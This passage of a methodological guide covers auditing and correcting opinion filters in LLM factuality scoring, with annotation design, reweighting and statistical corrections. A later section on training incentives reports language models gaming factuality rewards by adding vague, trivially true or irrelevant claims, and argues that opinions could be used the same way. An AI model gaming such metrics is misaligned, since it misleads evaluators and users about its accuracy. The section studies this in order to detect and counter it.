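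Most kept claims are plainly objective, so a sample of 150 may contain only one or two missed opinions. To find more, the team can add a third group of kept claims that contain a word such as "important", "strong" or "renowned". It should still sample the other kept claims, since not every opinion contains such a word.

### Collecting the labels

At least two people should label every claim without seeing the classifier's label or knowing which model wrote the claim. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge two models' claims about scientific concepts, mixed in random order, without telling them which model had written each claim. Annotators for an objectivity audit also shouldn't know that half of the claims in the sample are removed claims, because they might then expect many opinions and label doubtful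 claims as opinions.

The form needs a "not a claim" option, because an annotator who had to call a bare song title either objective or subjective could only guess. In Amatya and colleagues' audit, both annotators judged that 24 of the 300 items were not claims. In the paper's example from a biography of the singer Mindy Smith, VeriScore extracted song titles such as "Come to Jesus" as claims and marked them as supported.

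Annotators should also be able to mark claims as unsure. Amatya and colleagues told their annotators to choose "irrelevant" in doubtful cases, which makes the filter's removals look more accurate than they are. Settling the unsure cases by team discussion instead avoids favoring either label.

Annotators and most classifiers should see the user's question and the source sentence, but a small model may handle the extra text badly. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* tested how well six models decide whether evidence supports a claim. Adding the question and the full answer had comparatively little effect on GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5, but made all four small open models perform much worse. One of them, LLM-jp-4, labeled 54% of claims "supported" without this context and 93% with it, although its instructions were to judge only the target claim. Classifying objectivity is a different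 task, but context could affect a small classifier similarly. Running the classifier on the audit sample with and without context would test for this, and takes only a few hundred extra calls.

Some audits report results only for the claims on which the annotators agreed, which leaves out the hardest ones. In Amatya and colleagues' audit, the automatic relevance labels matched one annotator's on 84% of claims and the other's on 78%, but matched on 86% of the claims where the two annotators agreed. An objectivity audit should report results both for the agreed claims and for the full sample after the disputes are settled.

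### Reweighting the results

Suppose the annotators call 64 of the 150 removed claims objective and two of the 150 kept claims subjective. They then agree with the classifier on 234 of the 300 claims, or 78%. This is well below the agreement on the full output, because removed claims, where most of the errors are, make up half of the sample but a smaller share of the full output. Amatya and colleagues warn of the same effect in their own balanced sample.

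To correct for this, the team weights each sampled claim by the number of claims it represents. The 150 removed claims in the sample represent 700, so each counts as 4.67 claims. The 150 kept claims represent 9,300, so each counts as 62.

| | In the sample | Weight | Estimate for all 10,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed and subjective | 86 | 4.67 | 401 |
| Removed but objective | 64 | 4.67 | 299 |
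| Kept but subjective | 2 | 62 | 124 |
| Kept and objective | 148 | 62 | 9,176 |

After reweighting, agreement rises from 78% to 96% and kappa from 0.56 to 0.63. The estimates also suggest that the output contained about 525 opinions and that the classifier found 76% of them.

The estimate of wrong removals is more reliable than the estimate of missed opinions. The share of wrong removals is 64/150, or 43%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 51%, which is precise enough to show that the filter has a serious problem. The estimate of 124 missed opinions is based on only two claims, and the true number could be anywhere from about 15 to 440. The classifier may therefore have found nearly all of the opinions or only about half of them, so reporting the 76% estimate without its interval would mislead readers.

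The third group narrows this range. If 600 of the kept claims contain an evaluative word and people label 100 of them, each labeled claim represents six claims instead of 62. Finding one more missed opinion in that group would hardly change the estimate.

### Results for each evaluated model

A classifier can make more errors on one model's claims than on another's because the models write differently. Suppose the 700 removed claims come equally from two models. The annotators find that 20% of the removals were wrong for the first model, which writes plainly, and 66% for the second, which often mentions prizes and quotes reviews. The pooled figure is still 43%, but the filter has wrongly removed about 230 of the second model's objective claims and 70 of the first's. If many of the 230 were false, removing them has raised the second model's score.

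Reporting results separately for each model requires larger samples. If 50 claims per model are split evenly between removed and kept, each model has only 25 removed claims, and a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. About 100 removed claims per model would reduce the margin to 10 points. For six models, that means 600 removed claims and perhaps as many kept ones, which comes to 2,400 labels if two annotators label every claim.

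The annotators for *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* took about three minutes per claim to read the question and answer, inspect web pages and record a verdict. At that speed, 2,400 labels would take 120 hours. Judging objectivity should be faster because annotators don't have to look for evidence. A team with less time could audit only the models with close scores, because filter errors are most likely to change their ranking.

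Results can also depend on the annotator. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) checked three language models that judged whether sources supported a search system's claims. It gave each of two annotators a separate sample, balanced between the two verdicts, and counted misses and false alarms separately, which revealed opposite tendencies that a single agreement rate would have hidden. Grok 4.1 Fast agreed with one annotator on 80.4% of claims and with the other on 90.1%. In both samples it missed unsupported claims more than twice as often as it wrongly flagged supported ones (14 against 6, and 7 against 3), so its leniency was probably real. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that the first annotator accepted, which the paper attributes to the model's stricter standard for overstatement.

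### How much human validation exists

Almost no published studies appear to have used people to validate an objective/subjective label on model-written claims. Bouchard and colleagues, whose filter uses this label, report no human check of it. The closest studies use other labels, as the table shows.

| Study | What people labeled | Label | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 678 claims | Factual claim, opinion, not a claim, or other | – |
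| Metropolitansky and Larson | 6,490 sentences | Contains a verifiable factual claim, or doesn't | Krippendorff's alpha 0.72 |
| Joko and colleagues | 200 claims | Check-worthy or not | Kappa 0.67 and 0.58, for two extraction methods |
| Abu Ahmad and colleagues | 958 claims | Scientifically check-worthy or not | Kappa 0.29, raw agreement 77% |
| Amatya and colleagues | 300 claims | Relevant to the prompt or not | Kappa 0.54, raw agreement 84% |
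| *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* | 1,913 claims | "Unevaluable", alongside three verdicts | 94% on a sample of 50, for all factuality labels together |

Only Wang and colleagues tested a classifier against an explicit "opinion" label, and their data contained just 16 opinions. If a classifier found 12 of the 16, its true detection rate could be anywhere from 48% to 93%.

In Joko and colleagues' study, annotators judged only 64% of the claims from a VeriScore-style extractor to be check-worthy. That label excludes truisms such as "Water is wet" as well as opinions, so the other 36% were not necessarily opinions.

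#### Scientific check-worthiness

Abu Ahmad and colleagues took claims about 50 scientific and scholarly topics from two models, GPT-4o-mini and Perplexity's Sonar. In each of five fields, two people with at least a bachelor's degree in the field judged whether the claims were scientifically check-worthy. Their agreement, corrected for chance using kappa, was highest in the physical sciences and mathematics (0.43) and lowest in the arts and humanities (0.17), where they still agreed on 76% of the claims.

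The two annotators disagreed mainly about which claims to reject. The published counts imply that both accepted 654 of the 958 claims. At least one annotator rejected each of the other 304, but both rejected only about 85. An objectivity audit depends on these rejections, because the filter should remove the claims that people would reject.

Kappa can be unstable when one label is rare. For each of two topics, ultra-processed foods and vision transformers (a type of image-recognition model), the annotators agreed on 19 of 20 claims, but kappa was 0.00 for the first and 0.77 for the second. Both annotators rejected the same two claims about vision transformers, but there was no claim about ultra-processed foods that both rejected. Because kappa for a small group of claims can depend on one or two labels, an audit should report the counts next to it.

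The label also covers more than objectivity. The paper prints five claims that both annotators rejected, four as too vague and only one, about Jacques Derrida challenging scholars to rethink meaning, as a subjective opinion. The annotators disagreed on "Silver nanoparticles provide superior antibacterial coatings for medical implants." This claim lacks a comparison, but bacterial counts could settle it if one were added. The low agreement is therefore partly disagreement about how vague a claim can be and still be worth checking, and people who labeled only objectivity might agree more.

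#### Relevance

In the audit by Amatya and colleagues, the annotators agreed with each other on the relevance of 224 claims. They confirmed 99% of the labels where the language model had marked a claim relevant and 55% where it had marked one irrelevant. If this result holds for the full output, nearly half of the claims the filter removed should have been kept. The annotators had even been told to choose "irrelevant" when unsure, which should have made them confirm more removals.

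The published percentages imply that only about 65 of the 224 claims were automatically labeled "irrelevant", so the 55% figure has a margin of error of about 12 points. That figure also excludes claims the annotators disagreed on.

The model's labels agreed with each annotator's about as well as the annotators' labels agreed with each other (kappa of 0.62 and 0.53, compared with 0.54). Yet the filter's removals were wrong almost half the time, even though many researchers take this level of agreement as evidence that a model can replace a human annotator. The 55% concerns relevance, so it can't serve as an estimate for an opinion filter, but a team should not accept its own filter on the basis of kappa alone.

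#### Claims that nobody can evaluate

The annotators for *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* labeled 175 of 1,913 claims (9.1%) "Unevaluable". The claims came from answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. The share was 4.8% among claims that directly answered the question, 8.6% among supplementary claims and 24% among irrelevant ones. An audit that sampled only the main point of each answer would therefore underestimate the share of unevaluable claims.

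The language model that extracted the claims had instructions to check each one and revise it to be concrete and objectively verifiable. About 9% were still unevaluable, so the instructions did not remove the need for a separate filter. The model was Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, and a current one would probably leave fewer unevaluable claims.

The label has four subtypes, and only the first and last resemble opinions:

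- relative evaluations without a standard, such as a claim that a government allocates "a large budget" to scholarships
- hypothetical statements that don't assert that the event happened
- statements about the model itself, such as that it can't provide details
- value judgments and recommendations, such as that a government should be more transparent

A claim that a budget is large becomes checkable under these rules if it gives the amount. The paper doesn't report how many claims belong to each subtype, so the share of opinions is only known to be below 9.1% by the benchmark's strict count. A claim was labeled unevaluable only if all three annotators chose that label. If two chose it and the third found too little evidence, the final label was "not enough information". A majority vote would probably have produced a higher share of unevaluable claims.

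The 94% agreement is weak evidence that the "unevaluable" label is reliable. Two further annotators relabeled 50 claims, and a random sample of that size would contain only four or five unevaluable ones. The experiments also left out all the unevaluable claims, so no model was tested on recognizing them.

### Errors to look for

The annotators should write a short reason when a label is hard to choose, and the team should then group the errors. Four kinds of error are likely to recur. The first three cause false exclusions, so they appear among the removed claims, while the fourth appears among the kept ones.

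A classifier that reacts to single words will remove "*A Beautiful Mind* won the Academy Award for Best Picture" as subjective because the title contains "beautiful". In an audit, these errors will make the share of wrong removals higher for biographies of actors, writers and musicians than for answers about chemistry.

**Reported opinions.** A claim that a critic praised a novel can be checked, but the classifier may label it subjective because the praise itself is an opinion. The prompt in *CEA-LIST at CheckThat! 2025* states the rule about reported speech twice, the second time in capital letters, which suggests that the model kept making this mistake. In the audit, claims wrongly removed for this reason will contain verbs such as "called", "praised" and "considered". If a removed claim has no such verb but its source sentence does, decomposition dropped the attribution, and the decomposition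 prompt needs fixing rather than the classifier.

A classifier may label a vague false claim subjective, either because it is vague or because it is false. For example, "Iceland is densely populated" is vague but objective, since it implies a single scale, and it is false because Iceland has about four people per square kilometer. The CEA-LIST prompt could encourage this error through its instruction to label "unverifiable claims" subjective. This is the most harmful of the four errors. To detect it, the team can run the verifier on the removed claims that annotators called objective. If the evidence supports them much less often than the kept claims, the filter is raising the score by removing factual errors.

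Praise can have the form of a factual report. In Abu Ahmad and colleagues' study, VeriScore's extraction model accepted the claim "Staff in hospitals are motivated to strive for excellence in patient care," but both annotators rejected it as too vague. Phrases such as "is known for" and "is widely regarded as" make praise even harder to classify, because a survey could in principle show what people think. The guidelines need a rule for these phrases before labeling starts. Even a few errors of this kind matter, since each one in the sample may represent dozens of claims in the full output.

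The team can test the classifier for these problems using pairs of claims that differ in only one respect. They check whether the labels change only when they should.

| Error | First claim | Second claim | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in titles | Ron Howard directed *A Beautiful Mind*. | Ron Howard directed *Apollo 13*. | Both objective |
| Reported opinion | The critic called the novel brilliant. | The novel is brilliant. | Objective, then subjective |
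| Vague false claim | Iceland is densely populated. | Bangladesh is densely populated. | Both objective |
| Praise passed as fact | The clinic provides world-class care. | The clinic provides dental care. | Subjective, then objective |

A few dozen such pairs take little time to write, and the team can rerun them after every change to the prompt. They don't show how often an error occurs in real output, so they can't replace the sample. If the team changes the prompt because of what it found, it should draw a new sample for the next audit. The new prompt may do well on the old claims only because the team wrote it to fix the errors on those claims.

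## Correcting and reporting the score

An audit shows how often the classifier is wrong, but not how much its errors change the published score. The size of that change depends more on whether the filter removes true and false objective claims at the same rate than on how many it removes.

### From classifier errors to the score

Suppose a model writes T true objective claims, F false objective claims and S subjective claims. (In earlier formulas, S and T stood for supported and scored claims.) The filter keeps a share a of the true claims, b of the false ones and c of the subjective ones, and the grader marks a share u of the kept subjective claims as supported. If the grader makes no mistakes on objective claims, the measured precision is

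P = (aT + cuS) / (aT + bF + cS)

The correct value is T / (T + F). With T = 120, F = 40 and S = 40, that is 0.75. The table shows the values different filters would give if u is 0.2.

| Filter | a | b | c | Measured precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.640 |
| Loses 5% of objective claims, true or false | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.736 |
| Loses half of objective claims, true or false | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.724 |
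| Loses more of the false claims | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.765 |
| Loses more of the true claims | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.701 |

In the second row, the filter keeps 114 true claims, 38 false ones and four opinions. On average, the grader marks 0.8 opinions as supported, so the precision is 114.8/156 = 0.736.

If a and b are equal and no opinions get through, the two rates cancel and the score is correct no matter how many objective claims the filter discards. The filter in the third row discards 80 objective claims, but the score is off by less than three points. That error arises only because the four opinions now make up a larger share of what remains, though discarding so many claims does make the score noisier. The filter in the fourth row discards only six more false claims than the one in the second row, but this raises the score by three points.

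False exclusions therefore do the most damage when they depend on whether the claim is true. This is a realistic risk because a classifier may treat a false claim as "not a fact", as many survey respondents do.

The two kinds of error can also offset each other. In the fourth row, the lost false claims raise the score and the leaked opinions lower it. If the team improved the prompt so that no opinions got through, the score would rise from 0.765 to 0.781, further from the correct value.

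### Bounds from the removed claims

A team without human labels can still calculate how much the removed claims could affect the score. It scores them all as unsupported for a lower bound and all as supported for an upper bound. The filter in the fourth row removes 50 claims and keeps 150, of which 114.8 count as supported, so the bounds are 114.8/200 = 0.57 and 164.8/200 = 0.82.

These bounds hold whatever mixture of facts and opinions the filter removed, but they assume that every kept claim is objective and correctly graded. The gap between them equals the share of claims removed. For Llama 4 Maverick, the earlier estimates of that share give bounds of 0.51 and 0.77 on biographies, too far apart to rank it against most other models. On the science and geography questions, where the filter removed about 3% of claims, the bounds are 0.71 and 0.74.

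Having people audit the removed claims narrows the range. If they find that only 14 of the 50 were objective, the other 36 are excluded, and the bounds become 0.70 and 0.79. Running the verifier on those 14 claims would replace the bounds with a single estimate.

### Correction with audited error rates

Epidemiologists have a similar problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that mark answers correct or incorrect. If p is the share of answers the judge accepts, q₁ the share of correct answers it accepts and q₀ the share of incorrect answers it rejects, the corrected accuracy is

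(p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. A model that is right half the time gets a raw score of 0.60, which the formula corrects to 0.50. In simulations with this judge, the usual 95% confidence interval around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, while the corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time. The corrected interval is wider because it includes the uncertainty in q₀ and q₁. In one case, narrowing it to less than ten percentage points took about 200 human-labeled answers.

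An opinion filter needs a version with three kinds of claim. The pipeline observes how many claims it kept and marked supported, how many it kept and marked unsupported, and how many it removed:

- supported: aT + cuS = 114.8
- unsupported: bF + c(1 − u)S = 35.2
- removed: (1 − a)T + (1 − b)F + (1 − c)S = 50

With a, b, c and u from an audit, these equations give T = 120, F = 40 and S = 40, so the correct score is 0.75.

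The audit must estimate a and b separately, which requires checking whether the objective claims in the sample are true. If the team skips this check and uses the overall share of objective claims kept (146 of 160) for both, the corrected score is 0.781, which is worse than the uncorrected 0.765.

Even with separate rates, sampling error in the audit carries over to the corrected precision. If the audit estimates b from 100 false claims, 80 of which the filter kept, the 95% interval for b is about 71% to 87%. Across that interval, the corrected precision ranges from 0.72 to 0.77, even if the other rates are exact.

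### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines a small human-labeled sample with machine labels for everything else, without estimating separate error rates. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic version, which averages the machine labels over the full data and then subtracts the average difference between machine and human labels in the sample.

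Precision is a ratio, so a team can correct its numerator and denominator separately. Suppose the filter from the fourth row processes 10,000 claims. It keeps 75% of them, and 57.4% of all claims are both kept and marked supported. People then label a random sample of 400 claims.

| | Pipeline, all claims | Pipeline, sample | People, sample | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 75.0% | 296 | 316 | 75.0% + 20/400 = 80.0% |
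| Objective and supported | 57.4% | 232 | 242 | 57.4% + 10/400 = 59.9% |

The corrected precision is 59.9/80.0 = 0.749. The human labels alone would have given 242/316 = 0.766, which is too high because this sample happened to contain slightly too many supported claims. The pipeline's labels for the other claims make it possible to detect and correct this.

The method assumes that the human labels are right and that the sample is random. An audit that deliberately includes many removed claims must weight them first. The standard formulas also don't apply if a team chooses which claims to label next based on what it has found so far. Most of these methods assume a sampling plan fixed in advance, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), though newer extensions allow adaptive sampling.

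A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the machine labels' contribution by a number λ. At λ = 1 it is the basic method, and at λ = 0 it uses only the human labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that for a simple average, the estimate stays unbiased at any fixed λ, even if the machine labels are biased. A well-chosen λ also makes it at least as precise as human labels alone. The Rogan–Gladen correction does not guarantee that precision. Lee and colleagues tested seven judge models on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. For every judge, using the same number of human labels directly would have been more precise than applying the correction.

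Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that even basic prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. Lee and colleagues still prefer Rogan–Gladen because it works when the labeled sample and the test data differ in accuracy, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. Their simulations confirm that prediction-powered inference becomes biased when the accuracies differ.

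An opinion filter's error rates can differ between the evaluated models, so constant error rates are the harder assumption to defend. Drawing a fresh random sample from each model and using it with PPI++ is therefore safer.

#### When a correction makes a comparison worse

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows what can happen when two models share one correction. It compares Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on exam questions with known answers. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, with Mistral Large as the judge.

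| Subject | True difference | Raw judge scores | Shared Rogan–Gladen correction | PPI++ for each model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | +0.003 | −0.046 | −0.089 | −0.009 |
| Biology | +0.048 | −0.127 | −0.330 | +0.149 |

In biology, Gemma was better than Qwen, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Fiedler measures this with Youden's J (q₀ + q₁ − 1), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Rogan–Gladen divides by J, so a low value magnifies any mismatch between the models. PPI++ estimated the direction of the difference correctly but tripled its size, and its interval excluded the true value.

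These judges assessed answers rather than objectivity, and a good opinion filter should have a much higher J. But the same danger applies, so a team should estimate J for each evaluated model before reusing an audit. Close comparisons need extra care because, in the math results, the shared correction produced a clear winner between two practically equal models even though J did not clearly differ between them.

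*Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) is a good precedent for correcting a single component. The study used a parser to extract each model's final answer and corrected for the parser's errors with prediction-powered inference, separately for every combination of model, task and setup.

Correcting the filter leaves errors in the grader's verdicts unless people check those too. These errors also vary between the models being graded. *Verify with Caution* (2025) found that one automatic metric misestimated the error rates of some systems by 15 to 20 percentage points on one dataset, with larger misestimates for systems that hallucinated more.

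### The incentive to write opinions

The corrections above assume that the model's answers are fixed. The answers may change if developers train a model on a filtered score or use the score to choose between versions.

Suppose an answer contains nine objective claims, seven of them supported, and the model could add a tenth with a 50% chance of being supported. Adding it gives an expected precision of 7.5/10 = 0.75. Writing "she was a celebrated figure" instead gives 7/9 = 0.78, because the filter removes the praise. In general, leaving out a claim raises expected precision whenever its chance of being supported is lower than the precision of the other claims.

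F1@K weakens this incentive. If K is 20, the same answer scores 0.48 with the praise and an expected 0.50 with the risky fact. Adding a claim raises the expected score if its chance of being supported is more than half the current F1@K. But once an answer has K supported claims, recall can't rise, and the model again gains by avoiding doubtful facts.

Omitting claims can greatly improve accuracy. When Bouchard and colleagues removed the half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's biography claims that scored lowest on their confidence measure, accuracy rose from 0.72 to about 0.90.

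#### Evidence from training

The training experiments from 2025 and 2026 provide only indirect evidence because they tracked generic claims, irrelevant claims and answer length rather than opinions. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* trained Llama 3.1 8B with several rewards based on VeriScore. Its win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
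|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and number of supported claims | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and answer quality | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The reward for precision and supported claims produced the best factuality scores but the worst answers. The model learned to add true but general statements that had little to do with the question. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model in an early experiment replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed facts about immigration law. Rewarding answers that a judge model preferred to those of the original model mostly fixed this, but precision was 1.6 points lower than with a reward for precision alone.

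*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in Qwen3-8B. Training the model on VeriScore cut the share of incorrect claims in its long answers from 61.9% to 40.6%, but its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, fell from 54.7 to 42.2. The trained model tended to make "high-level, trivially true statements".

Vague praise would serve the same purpose as these statements, and it would be safer because no evidence could contradict it. A filtered reward therefore seems likely to encourage opinions, but these experiments don't show that it did.

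Amatya and colleagues confirmed that the reward from *Learning to Reason for Factuality* rises with the number of supported but irrelevant claims. Yet when they trained a model with this reward, only 36% of its biographies contained such claims, the lowest share among the methods that gave long answers. They trained for only a tenth as many steps as the original study, so the model may not have had time to learn to exploit the reward.

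#### Countermeasures

Chen, Asai and colleagues replaced the gradual score with a reward of 1 if nothing in the answer contradicts the retrieved documents and 0 otherwise. Incorrect claims fell to 37.5%, and the AlpacaEval score barely changed, at 53.9. On biographies, total claims per answer fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

This reward doesn't discourage opinions by itself, since an answer containing only praise contradicts nothing and would earn the full 1. The training also penalized the model for moving too far from its original behavior. When this penalty was too weak, the model wrote short, uninformative answers.

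Other countermeasures penalize answers that leave facts out. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* rewards answers for covering a checklist of facts as well as for being truthful. Compliments are not on the checklist, so a model that replaces a listed fact with one loses reward. Obvious and repeated facts can also inflate precision, which *Core* (2024) addresses by identifying the informative claims.

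A metric that counts supported claims shows whether higher precision came from saying less. In *Only Say What You Know*, Qwen3-8B's F1@K barely changed from 65.6 after training with either the VeriScore reward (65.2) or the all-or-nothing reward (65.8), while Llama 3.1 8B gained more than six points from either reward. Training Qwen3-8B to abstain when unsure cut its score to 30.2. Changing the training data instead of the reward involves a similar trade-off. In *Stick to What You Know* (2026), training a model only on claims it already knew reduced hallucinations but also led to fewer supported claims and more refusals.

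A judge of answer quality is probably the weakest protection against opinions, because it may score warm, confident praise highly. A more direct check is to compare the share of claims removed as opinions before and after training. If precision rises from 0.70 to 0.80 while the removed share rises from 5% to 20%, someone should read the removed claims. They may be real opinions or false claims that the model has learned to phrase as opinions, and the latter would lower b.

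A team can also test its opinion filter directly by adding a few compliments to existing answers, which should leave the filtered score unchanged. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) used a similar test, adding phrases without factual content to summaries to see whether metrics would score them higher.

### What to report

The table shows an example report for the filter in the fourth row of the first table, with counts rounded to whole claims. A real report would repeat the last four rows for every evaluated model.

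| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Definition | A claim is objective if evidence could in principle settle it. Predictions have a separate label. |
| Prompt | The full text, including worked examples and any context the classifier receives. |
| Model version | The exact version of the classifier, its settings and the date of the run. |
| Share removed | 50 of 200 claims (25%). |
| Audit | Of the removed claims, 14 were objective, and eight of these were false. Of the 150 kept claims, four were subjective. |
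| Scores | 0.64 without the filter and 0.77 with it. |
| Correction | 0.75 after correction. Scoring the removed claims both ways gives 0.57 to 0.82. |

When the audit covers only a sample, the report should also give the sample's size, how the team drew it, and confidence intervals. Fiedler recommends saying which sources of uncertainty an interval includes, and whether the compared models share a correction. Amatya and colleagues ask for claim counts and abstention rates, which would show when a model scores well by making few claims. In their tests, the method with the highest precision on biographies averaged 0.6 claims per answer.

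Published papers rarely report all of this. For example, the main results of Bouchard and colleagues give a single claim-level accuracy for each model on each dataset, so readers can't see what the filter changed.

If turning on the filter reverses the ranking of two models, evaluators should report the reversal and avoid naming a winner unless the audit shows which order is right. Fiedler similarly advises making a weaker claim when judges are unreliable, instead of choosing the correction that gives the most favorable result.
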